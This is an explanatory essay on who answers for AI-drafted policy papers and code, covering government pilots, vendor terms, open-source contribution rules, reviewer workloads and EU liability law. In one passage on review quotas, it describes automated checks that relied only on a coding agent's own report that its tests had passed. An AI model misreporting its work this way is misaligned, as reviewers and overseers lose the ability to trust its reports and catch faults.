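The largest government trials of AI assistants mostly measured time saved and didn't record how long people spent checking the output. In late 2024 the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants three months' access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, but some may have deducted checking time while others didn't.

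Even if the figure is right, it amounts to 2 hours and 10 minutes a week. The 17 hours needed to check 67 references thoroughly would use up the time one official saves in nearly eight weeks. Someone should check a policy paper's sources even when it's written without AI, so only part of that work is extra. But an official who starts from a generated list has to open articles she would already have read if she had written from them.

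The UK's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own Copilot pilot and found no robust evidence that the time people saved made them more productive. In the tasks it observed, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Ruth's work is closer to summarising than to data analysis, so the result is mildly encouraging for her. However, a summary of one report is much easier to check than a paper that draws on 20.

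### Reading thousands of public comments

Governments also use AI to sort responses to public consultations, which then influence the draft. The UK government built a tool called Consult and tested it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures. The government reported that the tool's themes were nearly identical to those officials had found by hand.

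For a later review of the water industry, the government said that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. This is one of the few cases where a government has published the checking time.

A tool can agree with human readers on nearly every response and still miss something serious. Suppose 20 of 2,000 people point out that a street closure would block the only route to a dialysis clinic. A tool that missed all 20 could still agree with the human readers on 99% of responses. Ruth would want to know about the clinic however few people mentioned it, so officials should check the responses the tool found hard to place and read a random sample in full. Two human readers often sort the same response differently, so disagreement with one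 of them doesn't prove the tool wrong.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyse public comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Former officials warn in the same piece that courts may overturn rules made with such tools. An agency will have trouble showing that it considered an important objection if it never noticed the objection.

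### Draft regulations in 20 minutes

The US Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini write much of the text of its regulations, ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on department records, meeting notes and interviews with six employees. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee came away with the impression that the staff's job would be to proofread.

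A first draft that takes 20 minutes leaves almost the whole month for checks. Finding people to do them is harder, because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The general counsel also said he didn't need "even a very good rule", only one that was good enough, and a reviewer who hears that from a senior official has little reason to hold up a draft.

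Agencies give their reasons in the preambles of these documents, though the presenter reportedly called most of what goes into them "word salad". *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes judges checking these explanations for errors of fact and logic.

Ascher argues that the department would let the model decide policy, not just write it up. The demonstration partly supports him, since the presenter entered only topic keywords and the model supplied whatever the document proposed. One employee said the document also seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation, which would mean that Gemini had produced the justification for a rule nobody had written. Ascher's other evidence is weaker. He presents a remark about humans merely monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions" as part of the plan, but ProPublica reported it as a transit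 official's prediction at a separate conference.

It is also unclear how far the plan has gone. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Two other administration officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

### What governments ask of their own staff

Official guidance mostly lets officials draft with AI and makes them responsible for the result. It offers less direction on who else should check their work.

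| | Use in drafting | Disclosure | Who answers for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Staff training covers drafting advice and correspondence | Departments should tell the public how and where they use AI systems | Each department's existing rules apply |
| Canada | Allowed, but staff may put only unclassified data into public tools | Staff should identify AI-generated content | The person who prepared it |
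| Australia | Allowed, but staff should assume that anything they enter into a public tool could become public | Agencies publish statements on their use of AI | The official, who must be able to explain and justify the advice |
| US federal government | The White House urges faster adoption, but its 2025 directives don't explicitly mention writing regulations | Agencies publish lists of their AI uses | The agency, which has to defend its rules in court |

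These forms of disclosure help different people. The UK's current principles, from its science and technology department (DSIT), suggest adding systems to a public register. Citizens can then find out that a ministry uses a drafting tool, but not whether the tool wrote the page they are reading. The UK government's older *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* told staff to cite the tool in a footnote, along with any sources they had given it. With such a footnote, the colleague formatting Ruth's references would have known that they needed a closer look.

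The Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work* is the most direct about responsibility. It tells public servants to take responsibility for what they prepare with AI, to check that it is accurate and not to delegate tasks that a person should complete. These duties all fall on the drafter, though, and Ruth, as the drafter, is the person least likely to notice that she has misread a study. The UK government's AI Playbook came closer to the workflow above, since the *AI Playbook Posters* call for "a trained and qualified person" to review outputs. The government has since replaced the Playbook with an online AI Knowledge Hub.

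In March 2026 a minister answered a House of Lords question about what measures ensured accuracy when civil servants drafted policy advice with AI. In her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she mentioned ethics frameworks, a training programme that had reached more than 221,000 civil servants, and large pilots to gather evidence on how well AI performs. Pilots can help by showing how often a tool makes mistakes, but they won't find the errors in a particular paper.

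### What contractors have to disclose

Governments also publish reports that consultants wrote for them, and the rules for these differ more. Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates within ten days of fake citations turning up in Deloitte's health care report, and it added a new submission form in January 2026. Suppliers must now declare "all intended uses" of AI in producing what they deliver, The Independent reports. The province can assess the risks before or after it awards the contract and can require a supplier to switch AI features off. The procurement minister said the province may also refuse or audit a proposed use.

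iAfrica credits this clause to the Canadian government, but it belongs to the province. The federal procurement department has a rule of its own, and requires suppliers to identify any use of AI in advance, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025).

A March 2026 draft clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, would have made contractors disclose every AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026). After criticism from industry, the GSA limited the final clause to contracts in which the government is buying AI. The clause leaves out AI that contractors use internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.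 A firm that drafts a report with its own chatbot would therefore usually have nothing to declare under this clause, though other terms in its contract might still apply.

Even compulsory disclosure has limits. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations". The new rules would have required it to declare that, but it could still have delivered the same false references. Robert Shepherd, a specialist in public management at Carleton University, told The Canadian Press that governments should fact-check consultants' reports and make firms prove that they did the research. A practical way to do this is to require consultants to submit the claims table with the report, so that the client can check a few rows before paying.

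### A policy draft has no test suite

These checks can ensure that a paper's facts are right, but the paper may still recommend the wrong thing. Software teams can run a program to see what it does, whereas a policy's effects may take years to appear, and people will disagree about what caused them.

Officials can test some parts of a policy on paper. If Ruth's draft bans "non-essential traffic" near schools, she can write down ten cases, such as a plumber's van, a grandmother with a disabled parking badge and a parent who is late for work. Two colleagues then decide separately whether the rule allows each one. If they disagree about four of the ten, the rule is too vague, however well it reads. The test takes less than an hour and would have suited the American grant rules, which a judge found too vague to follow.

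It is much harder to notice an option that isn't there. Suppose that the ministry is choosing between three measures, with these invented figures:

| Measure | Injuries prevented per year | Cost per year | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing streets | 10 | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Lower speed limit | 8 | €400,000 | €50,000 |
| Crossing wardens | 5 | €500,000 | €100,000 |

If Ruth asks the model to make the case for closing streets, the other two rows may never appear. If she asks which measure prevents the most injuries, closures come out first. If she asks where the ministry's money would do the most good, the speed limit comes out far ahead. Each answer could be accurate and properly sourced, yet the wording of her request would have decided the policy, possibly without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

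The model's wording can also influence people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some got suggestions from a model set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted towards it. However, the model was biased on purpose, and the participants were writing short posts on a subject they weren't responsible for. An official who has worked on road safety for ten years may be harder to sway, but she will also spend days with the draft, and nobody will have told her which side it favours.

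### What people should decide first

People should therefore settle a few things in writing before they ask for a draft. For her paper, Ruth could do this on one page. She would state the problem (children are getting hurt outside schools) without naming a solution, list the options the ministry already knows about, and explain how the ministry will choose between them, for instance by injuries prevented per euro, with a limit on how much longer residents' journeys may become. She would also give a provisional recommendation and say what evidence would change it.

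The page has to come before the draft because it is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think through a problem before they rely on an AI's answer. The best-known test of that method used decisions about food, and it may work less well for policy. But an hour spent on one page is worthwhile if it prevents officials from adopting a closure scheme without comparing it with alternatives.

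People frame problems badly too. Ministers often announce the solution first and ask for the evidence later, and officials who have worked together for years may all overlook the same option. Once Ruth has her own list, a model can help her find measures she has missed, groups who would lose out and the best case against her recommendation. If she asked the model first, she might adopt its list instead of writing her own. Some of its suggestions will be useless, but she can discard each of those in a minute, and she might never have thought of the good ones herself.

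After that, the model can do much of the writing. It can summarise the chosen studies, draft the background, turn the table of options into prose and cut 40 pages to ten. But Ruth should write the recommendation and the reasons for it herself, and the lawyer should write any text that will bind the public, or at least rewrite it clause by clause. These passages commit the ministry to something, and although they may take up only two of the ten pages, they are the ones the minister will have to defend.

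## Whom do vendors, projects and employers hold responsible, and is that fair?

A minister who has to defend a paper can call in the officials who drafted it, but the officials can rarely pass responsibility on to the company whose model wrote the text, because the company's terms of use usually rule this out.

### What vendors give users and what they ask in return

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as of February 2026. The vendors consistently let users keep the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and legal. OpenAI's terms, for instance, assign the output to the user and require the user to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. These terms cover ChatGPT in general, so they apply to policy papers as well as code.

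Some vendors also limit their liability. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. A customer who has paid $240 and loses $200,000 because of an error could recover at most $240 under that clause, about 0.1% of the loss. Companies normally sign commercial terms instead, which may be more generous.

The terms Treude read often require users to *indemnify* the vendor, which means covering its losses or legal costs. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, requires users to defend it against claims about what they put into its AI and what they get out. Replit asks users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of its platform.

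Some vendors also promise to indemnify their business customers, usually against claims that the output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. These promises don't usually cover output that is wrong. If Marta's invoice button contained code copied from a competitor, the vendor might pay the legal costs of the copyright claim, but it wouldn't cover losses from the leaked invoices.

OpenAI's indemnity for enterprise customers excludes beta services and doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A developer who turns off an annoying filter could therefore unknowingly remove their employer's protection.

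Vendors have a reasonable case for placing some of the responsibility on users. They can't know which customer owns which invoice, and a cheap subscription can't pay for insurance on every program someone writes with it. Treude criticizes the terms for treating everything an agent does as the user's own act, however much it did without supervision. That is reasonable for a tool that suggests one line and waits for a response, but harder to defend for an agent that changes 30 files while its user is away, or for a vendor like Cursor that also sells automatic approval.

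Treude also points out that developers rarely see these duties after opening an account. If Marta's employer bought the tool, she may never have seen them. In that case the contract normally binds the employer, and it doesn't settle what Marta and her employer owe each other.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Open-source projects mostly accept AI-assisted work on conditions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 popular repositories and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, later covered 2,000 repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations.

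| | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Allow AI help | 78% | 83% (for code) |
| Discourage or forbid it | 22% | 15% (forbid it for code) |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 49% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67% (a high level) |
| Make the contributor accountable | Not counted | 43% |

The first study counted projects that discourage AI together with those that ban it, so these figures don't show that projects are becoming more welcoming. The figures also cover only projects with a policy. In the later study, 245 of the 2,000 repositories (about 12%) had one, so most popular projects still have no written rule for contributors.

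Projects that assign responsibility don't all divide it the same way. Mastodon, a social network, makes the human contributor the "sole party responsible" for a contribution. The developers of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, hold contributors responsible for the code they publish and themselves responsible for what they merge and release. The uv rule seems fairer, since maintainers choose what to accept. It is also more realistic, because a contributor can disappear after the merge and leave the maintainers with the code.

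Disclosure rules vary even more. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" label on AI-assisted changes and forbids the "Co-authored-by" label, while Apache Kafka accepts either. The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, tell contributors to remove AI co-author labels and take full ownership of every line. ClickHouse doesn't require disclosure and compares AI to a keyboard.

Disclosure helps reviewers see where to look, but it doesn't make anyone accountable. It can also disadvantage honest contributors if reviewers are more suspicious of their work. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), survey respondents generally held people responsible for AI-assisted code and wanted clearer disclosure guidelines, though some saw downsides to disclosing AI use. Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript programs, tries to address this by promising not to penalize AI use while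 rejecting pull requests when it suspects contributors of hiding it.

### The Linux sign-off and two refusals

The Linux kernel project requires the person who signs a patch to review any AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for the contribution. Contributors end each patch with a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a person can legally make that certification.

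The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works. Someone could truthfully sign that they had the right to submit Marta's button without knowing about the missing ownership check, which is why the separate duty to review matters. According to Hora and colleagues, the kernel project recently stopped requiring contributors to name the AI model they used, to avoid giving proprietary software companies free advertising.

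Some projects refuse AI-written code altogether. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) quotes the maintainer of Shoelace, a library of ready-made parts for web pages, who won't knowingly accept AI-generated code even if the contributor has altered it. He wants to avoid the ethical and legal challenges that come with it. The maintainers of Immich, a photo manager, ask people not to submit AI-generated pull requests because these tend to need a lot of back-and-forth, which wastes the maintainers' time.

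In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) found several reasons for such policies, including scarce maintainer time, accountability, legal and quality concerns, and the wish to let newcomers learn. They point out that the effort of preparing a contribution used to deter many weak submissions and show that a contributor was committed enough to be worth helping. AI removes much of that effort, so maintainers need another way to tell who is serious.

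Some data supports Immich's complaint. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that 294 repositories that had adopted AI together received about 520 more pull requests per week than they otherwise would have. That is an average of fewer than two each, though some projects will have received many more. One-time contributors submitted more requests, and the share that maintainers merged was about 18% lower than expected.

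Some evidence suggests that policies change behaviour. According to Hora and colleagues' summary, a 2026 study of 385 policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich found more disclosure, more engagement from maintainers and richer review discussions after projects adopted a policy. Rahman and colleagues describe the same results only as associations. Maintainers who write a policy may already be more attentive, so we can't be sure that the policy caused the improvement.

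### What employers put in writing

There is much less evidence about employers, because companies seldom publish their internal rules. The best-known example is Amazon's reported sign-off rule, which Amazon denies. Public employers are more open. The Canadian government, for instance, tells public servants to take responsibility for what they prepare with AI.

MentorCruise's *The AI Usage Policy for Engineering Teams*, a company blog post with a template, proposes testing a team's policy by asking who is responsible for a change. By this test, the team has a policy if the answer names exactly one person, whatever its document contains. The post cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 that when many people contribute to a failure, the person who most visibly caused it is often not the one who made the decision behind it.

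The test is useful, but naming one person per change can hide that same problem. Naming one person for each question would be better. Marta could answer for what the button does, Joost for whether the customer data is safe, and the team lead for how many changes Joost has to review.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives a small example of a written rule, which its research team used for AI output in their own project. An AI model from a different company first criticised the output. Then at least one team member reviewed and revised it and took full responsibility for the final version. This makes a person answerable, but the published statement doesn't name them, so an outsider with a question would have to ask the whole team.

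Workers seem to accept responsibility even without a written rule. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) reports interviews with people who build software products with AI, and final responsibility always stayed with a person. One participant described the AI as the intern and their own role as the navigator. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* compares four expert programmers' writing from 2025 with a survey from 2026. Agents had become much more involved in the work, but people were still accountable for it. The people who sign off are therefore responsible for as much as before, although they do less of the work themselves.

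### Why it makes sense to hold the signer responsible

The main advantage of holding a person responsible is clarity. If a customer's invoices leak, the customer needs someone who will answer for it now, without waiting for an inquiry into how a model produced its output. A person who knows beforehand that they will have to answer can also prepare by keeping notes, asking questions and calling in a specialist.

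Responsibility should also give people a reason to refuse bad work. If Joost knows he will be held responsible for what he approves, he has something to lose by approving a change he doesn't understand. Experiments give this only mixed support, since telling people they are responsible doesn't reliably make them check more. But if approvals had no consequences for the reviewer, people who skimmed would do just as well as people who checked, and would finish sooner.

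Finally, without such a rule, people could too easily excuse themselves by blaming the AI. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that people were generally less willing to take responsibility for criticism of their text when an AI had helped write it. The tools in that study are old, but people are probably still tempted to shift the blame. An official who chose to use a model, decided what to ask it and sent the result to a minister can't reasonably treat the errors as somebody else's.

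### When nobody could have predicted the output

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. As Farrag and Saber summarise it, the operators can't be held responsible for what they couldn't predict, and the machine can't take responsibility either.

This argument is weaker for drafts than for machines that act immediately, because people can inspect a draft before it takes effect and so don't need to predict what it will contain. Marta couldn't have predicted that the agent would leave out the ownership check, but she could read the code in the pull request for as long as she liked before it affected anyone. Ruth could likewise have looked up the invented article before she sent her paper to anyone.

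The gap is wider when an agent acts on a live system, since no one can inspect a deletion before it happens. Even then, the person who gave the agent access probably knew it could be unpredictable. They may not deserve blame for the particular command, but they should answer for making it possible.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A reviewer can easily end up in this position, because their name is on the approval and everyone else's part is harder to see.

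*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports an experiment in which many mock jurors put some of the blame for a harm on an AI system. When they could no longer assign fault to the AI, they often shifted that blame to the person who had used it or even to the victim, though neither had done anything more. A rule that "the AI did it" is no excuse could have the same effect if nobody looks at who else contributed.

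It isn't always clear whether someone is in a crumple zone. After South Africa's Cabinet approved two documents with fabricated references, the departments suspended four officials, and no minister seems to have lost a post over it. The blame seems to have fallen on the people with the least power, but if those officials compiled the references, they also had the best chance to check them. The suspensions were also precautionary. To judge the case, we would need to know what the officials had been told to do, how long they had and whether anyone else was supposed to check.

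### Less credit for good work than blame for bad

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that users of generative AI get less credit for good results than blame for bad ones. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes this as "losing on both sides", since users take full responsibility but share the credit with the system. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) more cautiously treats the asymmetry as an influential claim. If the claim is true, people who rely more on AI risk more blame and earn less praise.

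Unequal credit and blame aren't necessarily unfair, though. Praise depends partly on skill and effort, so if an agent writes in ten minutes what would have taken Marta a day, she deserves less admiration for the work. But her customers still need privacy as much as before, so she has the same duty to protect it.

The imbalance is worse for reviewers. Marta at least gets credit for a new button. Few people notice when Joost stops a leak, but if he misses one, his name is on the approval. Reviewers had this problem long before AI, but it grows as they have to approve more changes, while others get most of the benefit of the extra output.

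### When forty changes arrive every day

Romanchuk and Bondar make the most direct argument against relying on individual approvals. They argue that when decisions arrive much faster than one person can understand them, approval becomes a ritual in which the reviewer still clicks the button but their understanding no longer affects the decision. They call the result a responsibility vacuum.

They also describe what happens after a failure. The reviewer points to the automated checks, which had all passed, but one of them may have relied only on the agent's own report that its tests had succeeded. Investigators find no one who both authorised the change and understood it, even though everyone followed the procedure.

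Suppose Joost's manager tells him to clear 40 changes a day, and he has five hours for it, or seven and a half minutes per change. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, he can carefully check only 15 a day. Four tests can help us decide how much responsibility he should bear.

| Test | Joost | His manager |
|---|---|---|
| Control | He can reject a change, but he can't reduce the number | Can lower the number or add reviewers |
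| Knowledge | He sees the code and a one-line task description | Hasn't seen the code, but can find out how long a check takes |
| Time | 7.5 minutes per change | Weeks in which to notice that this isn't enough |
| Benefit | He keeps his job and gets little credit for the faults he stops | Gets faster releases and meets targets |

How much control Joost has depends on whether rejecting a change counts as "clearing" it. If it does, he can refuse anything he doesn't understand and still reach 40. If only merged changes count, every refusal puts him further behind, which makes his right to refuse hard to use.

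Joost's knowledge depends on more than his skill. More time would have helped him think of the ownership check, though less than a sentence about it in the task description.

The benefit test is the most debatable, because someone can be at fault without gaining anything. But it seems fair that people who profit from taking a risk should bear more responsibility for any harm it causes. If Joost earned a bonus for every change above 30, he would have to answer for more of the result.

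### Dividing the missed faults

As an invented example, suppose Joost handles 40 changes a day, or 10,000 in 250 working days. If one in fifty has a serious fault, there are 200 faults. Suppose also that a careful 20-minute check finds 60% of them, and a check of seven and a half minutes finds 20%.

| Faults in 10,000 changes | Number | Who should answer if they get through |
|---|---|---|
| Even a careful check would miss them | 80 | The company, which releases software knowing that review isn't perfect |
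| A careful check would find them, but a short one doesn't | 80 | The manager who set the number |
| Even a short check would find them | 40 | Joost, if he didn't look |

If Joost uses the time he has, 160 faults get through, half of them because of the number his manager set. If he approves everything unread, all 200 get through. He then has to answer for the extra 40, but blaming him for the other 160 would be unfair.

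The faults in the first row aren't a sign of laziness. Farrag and Saber cite an older study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which only 14% of 570 review comments at Microsoft concerned defects. More of the comments were about other improvements to the code.

This division works for a year's faults but is harder to apply to a single one. The company could give the faulty change to several colleagues who haven't seen it, allowing some seven minutes to review it and others 20. If most of them find the fault in seven minutes, Joost probably should have found it too. If they need 20, the problem was mainly the time limit.

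Joost might also find more faults by ignoring the spirit of the instruction. If he checked 15 changes a day carefully and approved the other 25 unread, he would find 45 faults a year instead of 40, and he could choose the riskiest changes to check. But he would also have approved thousands of changes under his own name without opening them, which is defensible only if his manager has agreed to it beforehand.

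### What the manager owes

Romanchuk and Bondar think every solution to this problem has drawbacks. An organisation can limit the number of changes to what people can understand, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each change, or let software approve changes and accept liability for the results. They claim that better tools and training can't solve the problem by themselves, because the rate of changes can always increase further.

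Their argument is limited because it assumes that the organisation values speed over careful checking and has nobody responsible for the batch, and both of those are choices. The responsibility vacuum exists for a single change, which nobody may have understood, but not for the workload. A manager decided that there would be 40 changes, had the authority to make that decision, and could have worked out its consequences by timing how long a careful check takes.

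The manager should therefore base Joost's quota on how long a check takes, and give him the right to refuse a change without being punished for falling behind. If the company still wants 40, the manager should personally sign off on the 25 that nobody can check carefully. After a leak, the manager should explain the quota to the customer and senior management before anyone asks Joost what he missed.

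The manager may have had little choice either. At the company studied by He and colleagues, for example, the chief technology officer set the target of doubling output. In such a case, the search for who is responsible should continue up the hierarchy to someone who could have changed the target or hired more reviewers.

Joost should still tell his manager that he can't check 40 changes properly, and he shouldn't pretend that he has. If he has looked only at the test results, he can write "tests passed, code not read" next to his approval. A manager who objects to that note is asking him to sign for a check he had no time to do.

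## Whom does the law hold responsible when AI-drafted work causes harm?

An injured customer doesn't have to accept how Joost and his manager divide the blame for missed faults. When software causes harm, the law mostly holds the company that released it responsible, and seldom makes the employee who approved a change pay. Lawyers are personally responsible for the court documents they sign, but officials face no comparable penalty for signing policy papers.

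### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The manufacturer is the company that develops the program, has someone else develop it or sells it under its own name, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

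Information is not a product under the directive, so Ruth's policy paper falls outside it. The directive also excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. So a volunteer who contributes a faulty AI-written patch isn't liable under these rules, but a company that builds the patch into a product it sells can be liable for the harm. A project policy that makes the contributor solely responsible doesn't remove the company's liability.

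The new rules cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", excluded that day until the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to the 8th. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so both sets of rules will be in force for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

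Software changes often, so it can be hard to tell whether the old or new rules apply. Under the directive, an update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product. A program first sold in 2024 probably stays under the old rules until it receives such an update. Adding one download button seems unlikely to qualify, but courts have not yet decided how much change is enough.

Each member state must also write the directive into its own law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland hadn't published even a draft as of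 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself and has to rely on existing national law.

The UK is further behind. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software as a product, and it is consulting until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

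### What an injured person has to prove

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that Marta or Joost was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a security weakness can make it defective.

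The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It also distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data, and a privacy violation or a purely financial loss doesn't create liability by itself.

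Suppose an AI-written update to a photo app deletes a woman's family pictures. If she can restore them from a free backup, she has no material loss to claim. If a recovery firm charges her €600, she can claim the €600. But if the update shows her pictures to strangers and leaves the files intact, she can't claim under the directive and has to use data protection law.

She can't see the app's code, so proving the defect could be hard. A court must therefore presume a defect in any of three situations:

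- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

A photo app that deletes photos after a routine update would probably meet the third condition. If the damage is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

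These rules make records of testing and review more valuable. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and even to compile new documents. Germany's act extends such orders to third parties, including software suppliers, so a coding tool's supplier might have to produce the log of an agent's session. If a third party refuses, the court can impose penalties but doesn't presume a defect.

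Joost's note "tests passed, code not read" could also be disclosed this way. It wouldn't settle a claim under the directive, which doesn't depend on how careful the company was, but it could hurt the company in a negligence case. A company without records will find it harder to disprove a presumed defect, though some managers may conclude that writing less down is safer.

### Excuses that don't work

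Under the directive, the company can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited a weakness. If it controls the updates, it can't argue that a later update introduced the fault. A contract can't limit what it owes the injured person either, so a clause capping liability at $100 would have no effect on this kind of claim.

Companies can still divide the cost between themselves. A manufacturer that uses a small software firm's product as a component may agree not to demand money back from the firm, but the injured person still gets paid.

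A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, which may limit the use of this defence for unpredictable AI. Marta's missing ownership check wouldn't qualify, since anyone with two accounts could have found it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law doesn't offer this defence.

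How courts will treat everyday software faults is uncertain. The German article *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* expects the first rulings to clarify which ones justify compensation.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Unlike product liability, which starts with an injury, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security duties on manufacturers before anyone is hurt. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and any weakness in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later (Legal 500, *EU Legislation Roundup*, 2026). A team that has never read its own code could struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline.

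Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, deal with weaknesses as they appear and provide security updates, generally for at least five years. A breach of these rules can also lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive, which could help an injured person's claim.

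The act covers products with digital elements, such as a phone app or an accounting program. An online service is covered only if it is part of such a product, so Marta's invoice page probably is if the company's installed program depends on it, and probably isn't if it is a separate website. According to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026), the European Commission published non-binding guidance on such questions in July 2026, with 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts.

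Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a person's duties for open-source software depend on their role. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) contrasts developers who make money from their software with those who accept donations and earn no profit. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a further category, "stewards", as organisations that systematically support open-source products intended for commercial use. A typical steward is a foundation that looks after a widely used library. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, mainly to keep a security policy and cooperate with the authorities.

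A company that uses open-source code in its product must check that the code doesn't make the product insecure. Volunteers can therefore expect more questions from companies about who reviewed a change, even though the act doesn't require the volunteers to answer.

### How far the AI Act's oversight rules reach

The EU AI Act's human oversight rules don't cover Joost's work, though they would suit him very well. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

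The list of high-risk systems includes AI that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. It doesn't include ordinary coding agents or chatbots that help officials draft papers. If Marta's company used an agent to build a recruitment system, Article 14 would apply to the recruitment system but not to the agent. If Joost's manager used AI to judge his performance from the number of changes he approved, that AI could well be high-risk, because the list covers systems that evaluate workers.

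Neither article applies yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 50 matters more to Ruth. Since August 2026, it has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. So Ruth's ministry could publish her paper without a label once it had gone through clearance. The article doesn't specify how careful the review must be, so the ministry might claim this exception even if nobody opened the sources during clearance. No court seems to have decided whether such a review is enough.

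### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

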